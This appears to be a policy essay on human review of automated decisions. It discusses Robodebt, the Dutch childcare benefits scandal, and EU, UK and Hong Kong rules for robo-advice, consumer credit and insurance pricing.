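In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected, paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement, and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers bore nearly all of the financial cost. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and severely criticised ministers and senior officials by name. In 2024 an official inquiry found 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, but several had already left and escaped most penalties.

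A duty of prior review would probably have prevented many of the debts, partly because checking hundreds of thousands of files would have eliminated the savings that made the scheme attractive. But if officers had been instructed to accept an average as proof, they would have confirmed the debts. Requiring evidence of what a person earned in each fortnight before raising a debt would have protected people better, whether an officer or a computer applied the rule.

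### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is worse for people who trust human review, because officials were already reviewing the applications that the model flagged. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model sent the riskiest applications to officials and did not stop any benefits itself. The officials examined these applications by hand, but they received no explanation of why a particular family had scored so high.

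Much of the harm had little to do with the model. Fraud teams investigated whole groups of parents, including about 300 who used the same childcare agency, and stopped their payments without establishing what each parent had done. Officials also demanded repayment of a full year's benefit for small failings, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes.

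The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry had concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the courts and parliament as well as the government. The government resigned in January 2021, although its prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next one. The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, and many waited years for a full settlement. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, which had immunity as part of the state.

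Supporters of human involvement hope that people will speak up when decisions are wrong, as one official did. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the memo. In 2024 she became the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents.

A rule that only required a person to be involved would have changed very little here, since the authority could have shown that officials reviewed the high-risk files. Reviewers who could see the reasons for a score might have noticed the role of nationality, and protection for staff who objected might have helped someone like Palmen. The demands to repay a full year's benefit, however, followed from a strict reading of the law that the highest administrative court accepted until October 2019, so an official who studied a family's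 file carefully could still have demanded the money.

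## Financial advice, credit and insurance

Financial firms use AI to recommend products, decide who can borrow and set insurance prices, and mistakes affect customers differently in each case. When a savings app recommends a bad fund, the customer makes the final choice and may not notice the damage for ten years. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the bank makes the choice, and the applicant learns the result at once but not the reason. A customer whose insurer overcharges her by €12 a month still gets her policy, so she has little reason to suspect a mistake.

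EU law has separate rules for each, with different starting dates:

| Rules | Service | What a person must do | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2023/2673 | Financial contracts sold online, unless another EU law has its own rules on explanations | Explain the contract to a consumer who asks | 19 June 2026 |
| Directive 2023/2225 | Consumer credit | Explain the assessment, hear the consumer and review the decision, on request | 20 November 2026 |
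| Investment suitability rules | Investment advice and portfolio management | Nothing specific, but the firm stays fully responsible | January 2018 |
| AI Act | Credit scoring of individuals; risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Supervise the system | 2 December 2027 |

### A person to explain the product

Robo-advice is financial advice or portfolio management that an algorithm produces with little or no human contact. Directive 2023/2673, on financial contracts concluded at a distance, seems at first to give everyone who uses robo-advice a right to human intervention. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 16d requires sellers to explain a proposed contract free of charge before the consumer signs, so that she can judge whether it suits her needs and finances. If the seller uses online tools, she can request and obtain human intervention before signing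 and, "in justified cases", afterwards. The seller must prove that it complied.

This is only a right of access to a person. The European Parliament says its purpose is to help consumers understand how the contract will affect their finances.

The right also doesn't apply where another EU law has its own rules on explaining the product. A recital lists the laws on investments, mortgages and insurance distribution among those that do. Most robo-advice concerns investments, so many of its users probably can't rely on the right, even though another recital gives robo-advice and chatbots as examples of the tools that trigger it. The right matters more for products without such rules, such as many savings accounts.

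The directive applies from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Ireland wrote it into national law this year. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes the result as a right to speak to a person instead of an AI chatbot when buying financial products.

### Suitability and responsibility

Investment customers have a different protection. Before recommending an investment, a firm must ask about the client's knowledge, finances, goals and tolerance for losses, and it may recommend only what suits the client. Under EU rules, automating this assessment does not reduce the firm's responsibility for it. A firm therefore can't defend an unsuitable recommendation by blaming its software, and having an employee sign the recommendation gives it no legal advantage.

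The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, says in its suitability guidelines that robo-advisers should tell clients exactly how far people are involved and whether, and how, clients can reach a person. Firms should also detect contradictory answers, such as those of a client who can't afford any loss but wants the highest return, and employ staff who can monitor the algorithm. In a May 2024 statement on AI, ESMA added that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. However, ESMA does not expect an adviser to approve each recommendation.

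These duties bind investment firms. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot where to put her savings may get a detailed answer from a company that never agreed to such duties.

### The approaches in London and Hong Kong

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan special rules for AI. It relies mainly on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and lets them decide where that takes human involvement. Opponents of a general requirement to involve a human want a similar approach.

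The FCA also makes senior executives personally responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms must give named executives responsibility for parts of the business. The FCA can penalise an executive for a breach of the rules in their area if it shows that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The person accountable for a lending model is therefore someone who could have tested it or refused to buy it, rather than an officer with four minutes for each file. But the regime doesn't specify how much testing of an AI system is reasonable. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance on this by the end of the year.

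Penalising an executive doesn't give a rejected loan applicant a remedy, but a British customer can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free, open to very small businesses and able to make decisions that bind the firm. The service won't normally overrule a lender's commercial judgement, but it can examine whether the lender treated the applicant fairly, which gives the applicant a review by a human the lender doesn't employ.

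The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, asks more directly for human involvement. In August 2024 it told banks to keep a human in control of generative AI's output to customers during the early stage of its use. It also asked them, as far as practicable, to let customers opt out and request human intervention, or at least to offer a review of the AI's decision. Limiting the first duty to an early stage is sensible, since a reviewer who improves a mediocre system's output may make a very good system's output worse. But the authority didn't define when that stage ends, and banks and customers may disagree about whether it already has.

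### What Dutch practitioners want

For *AI-Based Financial Advice* (2025), Brüggen, Gianni and colleagues asked people in the Dutch financial sector what good automated advice would be and what could go wrong with it. They focused on holistic advice, which considers a household's savings, mortgage, insurance and pension together. No company offered fully automated holistic advice when they wrote.

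The researchers first had to define good advice, because an algorithm needs an objective. They drafted a definition after a workshop with experts and interviews with 16 consumers, then revised it over three further meetings with pension funds, insurers, regulators, ministries and academics. Under the final definition, which doesn't require a human, good AI-based advice is based on accurate and sufficient data about the person, aims to improve their well-being, shows the consequences of each choice, recommends concrete steps and is understandable for everyone.

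Brüggen and colleagues interviewed nine policymakers and industry experts about the ethical questions. Each had at least ten years' experience, and the interviews averaged 46 minutes. The researchers sorted the answers under the four principles of the EU's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. They chose these guidelines because experts from several disciplines had contributed to them, and because the guidelines build on human rights and connect abstract values to practical requirements. They added trust as a fifth heading after the interviewees raised it more often than any other issue.

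The practitioners disagreed about the value of a human adviser. Participant B, who develops insurance and pension software, said young customers don't want to make appointments and would rather get advice on demand, "ideally without human intervention". Participants A, C and F put more weight on being able to question an adviser, because the answers help them judge whether to trust the advice. Participant H once went to an adviser with only a vague goal and clarified it by talking, which H could hardly imagine doing with a machine.

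Part of this objection no longer applies, since people can now question a chatbot for as long as they like. Participant A's complaint of not knowing "what drives the algorithm" still holds, because a customer can get fluent answers without learning whether the provider earns a commission on the fund it recommends. She may not know this about a human adviser either, so a rule requiring providers to disclose commissions, or banning them, would help her more than a conversation would.

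Participant D, a compliance manager at an insurer, wanted people to check credit data by hand, because a former partner's or previous tenant's debt can wrongly lower someone's score, and companies often skip the check once the system has flagged a customer. But D doubted that human advisers often decide better than an algorithm, and suspected that bias might be worse without AI. These views are compatible if people establish the facts and the system makes the prediction. This division also fits the experiments on reviewers, who did well when they could look things up and often did badly when they second-guessed a forecast.

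The participants agreed less about objectivity. Participant E thought that carefully selected data could in theory produce an algorithm without undesirable bias, and that it was nearly impossible for a human adviser to be free of such bias. Participant C was "very cautious in claiming objectivity", because programmers are human too, but considered the risk of bias lower when many people examine one algorithm than when each adviser has to watch their own prejudices every day. The participants accepted that a standard model would fail people with unusual circumstances.

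Several participants distinguished satisfied customers from well-advised ones. Participant I gave the example of a borrower who is delighted to get the largest possible mortgage even though a good adviser would have recommended something else. A robo-adviser that learns from customer ratings could easily learn to please people in this way, and so could a human who depends on repeat business.

The interviewees were eight men and one woman, all from the Dutch sector, and some build or sell the tools under discussion. Netspar, a pension research network whose partners include pension funds and insurers, funded the work. The interviews show which arguments practitioners find persuasive, but not how common each view is. Brüggen and colleagues also judged that, of the 18 points they had identified, 8 apply to personal advice, 11 to hybrid advice (in which software assists a human adviser), and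 all 18 to fully automated advice. This count doesn't show that automated advice is the most dangerous, because they had found the points by asking about automated advice, and some are benefits, such as making advice easier to obtain.

They found the EU guidelines too abstract to use directly, so they turned the seven requirements into a list of questions for companies to ask themselves. Five more industry experts tested the list in May 2024 and especially valued it as a way to start a conversation. But a company whose answers are poor does not have to explain them to anyone.

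### Cheap advice that people don't trust

Participant E pointed out that the people who can pay for financial advice are not necessarily those who need it most. Brüggen and colleagues cite surveys in which only 33% of Americans had ever spoken to a financial adviser, and half of Dutch people called the cost a barrier. Robo-advice in the United States typically costs 0.25% to 0.35% of the customer's investments a year, compared with about 1% for a human adviser. Yet low-income households rarely use it, and many get their advice from social media instead.

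One explanation is distrust, much of which financial advisers have earned. A study of US advisers from 2005 to 2015 found that 7% had a record of misconduct. About half of those lost their jobs, but many found another in the same industry within a year. Customers extend this distrust to new robo-advisers, which have no track record to counter it. They can't inspect a robo-adviser's algorithm, so they can't distinguish an honest service from a bad one and may avoid both. On this argument, requiring a human in every case would raise the price without solving the problem, since humans caused much of the distrust.

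One proposal is for a regulator to do the checking. A robo-adviser would have to pass four "gateways" to get a provisional licence:

- *Competition*: whether it offers real choice, without tying customers in or serving a parent company's interests.
- *Competence*: whether its staff understand both finance and the software and can explain the advice.
- *Bias*: whether it tests for unfair treatment and corrects what it finds.
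- *Safety net*: whether it protects data and can put things right when the advice goes wrong.

An independent auditor would then score the firm every year on ten measures for each gateway. The regulator would publish all four scores, because a total alone can be misleading. A firm that scored 10, 10, 10 and 2 would get 32 points out of 40 and beat a firm that scored 7 for every gateway, which would get 28, even though the first firm's customers would have almost no protection when something went wrong. Firms that scored too low could lose their licence.

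So far the scheme has only hypothetical examples. Nobody has shown that its 40 measures predict misconduct, which often goes undiscovered, or that a high score correlates with good investment results.

Kaminski and Urban, who argue for a right to contest AI decisions, would probably make the more basic objection that a rating helps people choose an adviser but does little for a customer who has already received bad advice from a highly rated one. She needs somebody who can review her complaint and compensate her. Scholars concerned with accountability would add that a firm could point to its public rating as a stamp of approval, much as it might point to a human reviewer. The safety-net gateway could answer both objections if it required a working complaints process and enough money to pay claims, and if the auditor tested both with real complaints. Each successful complaint would then compensate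 a customer and provide evidence about the firm's score.

### How good automated advice is

Automated financial advice should be compared with the advice people actually get. In one audit study, researchers sent people posing as clients to human advisers, who tended to reinforce the clients' investment mistakes instead of correcting them. In a study of investors who adopted a robo-advice tool, those who had held too few different shares became better diversified and earned more for the risk they took. Investors who were already well diversified traded more without doing better. People chose whether to use the tool, so some of the improvement may reflect who adopted it.

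Tests of general AI models have also been fairly encouraging. Brüggen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, in which GPT-4 proposed suitable portfolios but put too much money into the investor's home country and barely adjusted for how long the money would stay invested. The second fault can be expensive. If someone has €20,000 for a house deposit she needs in two years, puts 80% of it into shares and shares fall by 40%, she has €13,600 left and little time to wait for a recovery, unlike someone retiring in 30 years. A later study from the same group, covering 32 models and 64 investor profiles, again found generally suitable advice with some bias towards the home country, and no evidence that the models discriminated by sex.

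Researchers gave these models complete and accurate descriptions of investors, whereas real customers leave things out and get things wrong. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots in 2025 how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free savings account, ChatGPT and Copilot didn't notice that the allowance was £20,000. Today's models are considerably better, so the error rates in these tests are out of date. The type of mistake still matters, because a good adviser has to correct false assumptions in a customer's question as well as answer it.

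Adding a human may help more by building trust than by improving portfolios. A study of a large US hybrid service, which assigned clients to advisers almost at random, found that a client's likelihood of leaving depended partly on the adviser. Keeping a nervous client from selling everything in a crash can be worth more than a slightly better choice of funds. This doesn't mean a human should approve every recommendation, because an adviser's time can cost more than a small account brings in. A 0.3% annual fee on €2,000 of savings is €6. At €60 an hour, 30 minutes of an adviser's time would use up five years of fees.

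For ordinary advice, the best safeguards are access to a person, supervision of the algorithm and full liability for the firm. The customer already decides whether to follow the advice, but she is a weak check on it because she sought help with something she couldn't judge herself. Human review beforehand makes sense for a few large choices that are hard to undo. British rules already require anyone who wants to give up a guaranteed pension worth more than £30,000 to first take regulated advice, which a qualified specialist must give or check. A service that trades on the customer's behalf needs stricter supervision than one that only makes recommendations, because she can no longer reject each trade before it happens.

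### A second look at a refused loan

Directive 2023/2225, the new Consumer Credit Directive, requires much more than an explanation of the product. Under Article 18 in the Council of the EU's text, a consumer has three rights whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. She can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, give the lender her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay and inform her of the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

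Because of the word "involves", the applicant can ask for a review even after an officer has genuinely examined the file, unlike under Article 22 of the GDPR. This removes most of the incentive to add an officer merely to avoid the rule. The notice should also lead more people to request a review.

The directive also restricts what information lenders can use in the assessment. They may not use health data, other sensitive categories of data, or information from social networks. They must verify the information they rely on and can't base the assessment only on credit history. If a lender refuses credit because of a database entry, it must identify the database and the kinds of data it used. A borrower with a former partner's debt on her record, as in Participant D's example, could then find the mistake and have it corrected before she applies elsewhere.

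Article 18 sets no deadline for the review, doesn't require a reviewer who was not involved in the original decision, and doesn't say what the reviewer must examine. *Anthropocentric AI for EU Consumer Lending* (2024) proposes combining human oversight with a layer of software agents to make the scoring explainable. That could help a reviewer understand the score, but it wouldn't give her the time or authority to act on what she learns. New facts can change the assessment, but she can't approve a loan because of hardship alone, since the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay.

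The electrician gets none of this, because the directive protects consumers and she wants the van for her business. If she were borrowing the same €15,000 for a family car, the bank would have to tell her about the review and let her explain the seven-month gap. For the van, she has to rely on Article 22. The AI Act makes no such distinction. As Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes, it lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", and the electrician is a natural person even when she borrows for work.

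The Greek news report *Ενισχυμένη προστασία καταναλωτών στα δάνεια* (Χαλδούπης, 2026) describes the new credit rules as in force across the EU since 20 November, but some countries are late. In October, the European Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its law, and *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (Qué!, 2026) reported that borrowers there did not yet have the new guarantees.

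Review on request, with this kind of notice, is the right basic duty for credit. It lets a reviewer consider cases where the applicant has information the system lacks, and it doesn't affect instant approvals. The duty should cover sole traders too, since a model is as likely to misread their income as anyone else's. Supervisors have to protect people who don't ask for a review, for example by regularly checking a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

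### Insurance prices and claims

The AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they assess an individual's risk or set prices for life and health insurance, but it doesn't list car or home insurance. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms that the rules for these high-risk systems share the postponed start date of 2 December 2027. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, objected when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus reforms. He told Euronews (2025) that people could pay more for insurance because of a prediction about their health, without their knowledge or consent.

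A human reviewer would have trouble spotting such a case. Suppose an insurer charges people who once had a certain illness €500 a year for life cover. An employee who opens one file sees the illness and a somewhat high premium, and nothing looks wrong. An analyst who compares groups may find that the insurer pays out 70% of its other customers' premiums in claims, but only €250 a year for each person in this group. At the same ratio, they should pay about €357. The mistake is in the tariff, so nobody can see it in a single file. Review on request still helps a little, because the employee can correct a wrong date of birth or a claim that belongs to somebody else.

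Supervision therefore suits pricing best, with the insurer regularly comparing premiums and claims across groups and reporting the results to its regulator. These comparisons can't settle which differences are acceptable, because a price can match the risk exactly and still be unfair. Lawmakers have to decide that, as they did in the Consumer Credit Directive. Insurers selling cover linked to a loan may not use data about a past cancer diagnosis once a set period has passed since treatment ended. Each country chooses the period, up to a maximum of 15 years. The rule protects every former patient, including those who would never have asked for a review.

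Brüggen and colleagues add that comparison websites can pass on the bias in insurers' prices. If ten insurers all overcharge a customer for the same bad reason, a site that accurately ranks their policies by price doesn't help her, and neither would a human adviser reading from the same ranking.

Claims call for a different duty, because the insurer is deciding about something that has already happened to a particular person. If it refuses to pay for an operation, or accuses a policyholder of setting fire to his own shop, a competent person should examine the evidence before the refusal takes effect. These decisions are rarer than price quotes, the harm can be severe, and the customer often has facts that are missing from the file. California already requires such a review for decisions about medical necessity. For a €90 claim for a lost suitcase, an automatic decision with human review on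 request is enough, and most travellers would prefer to be paid quickly.
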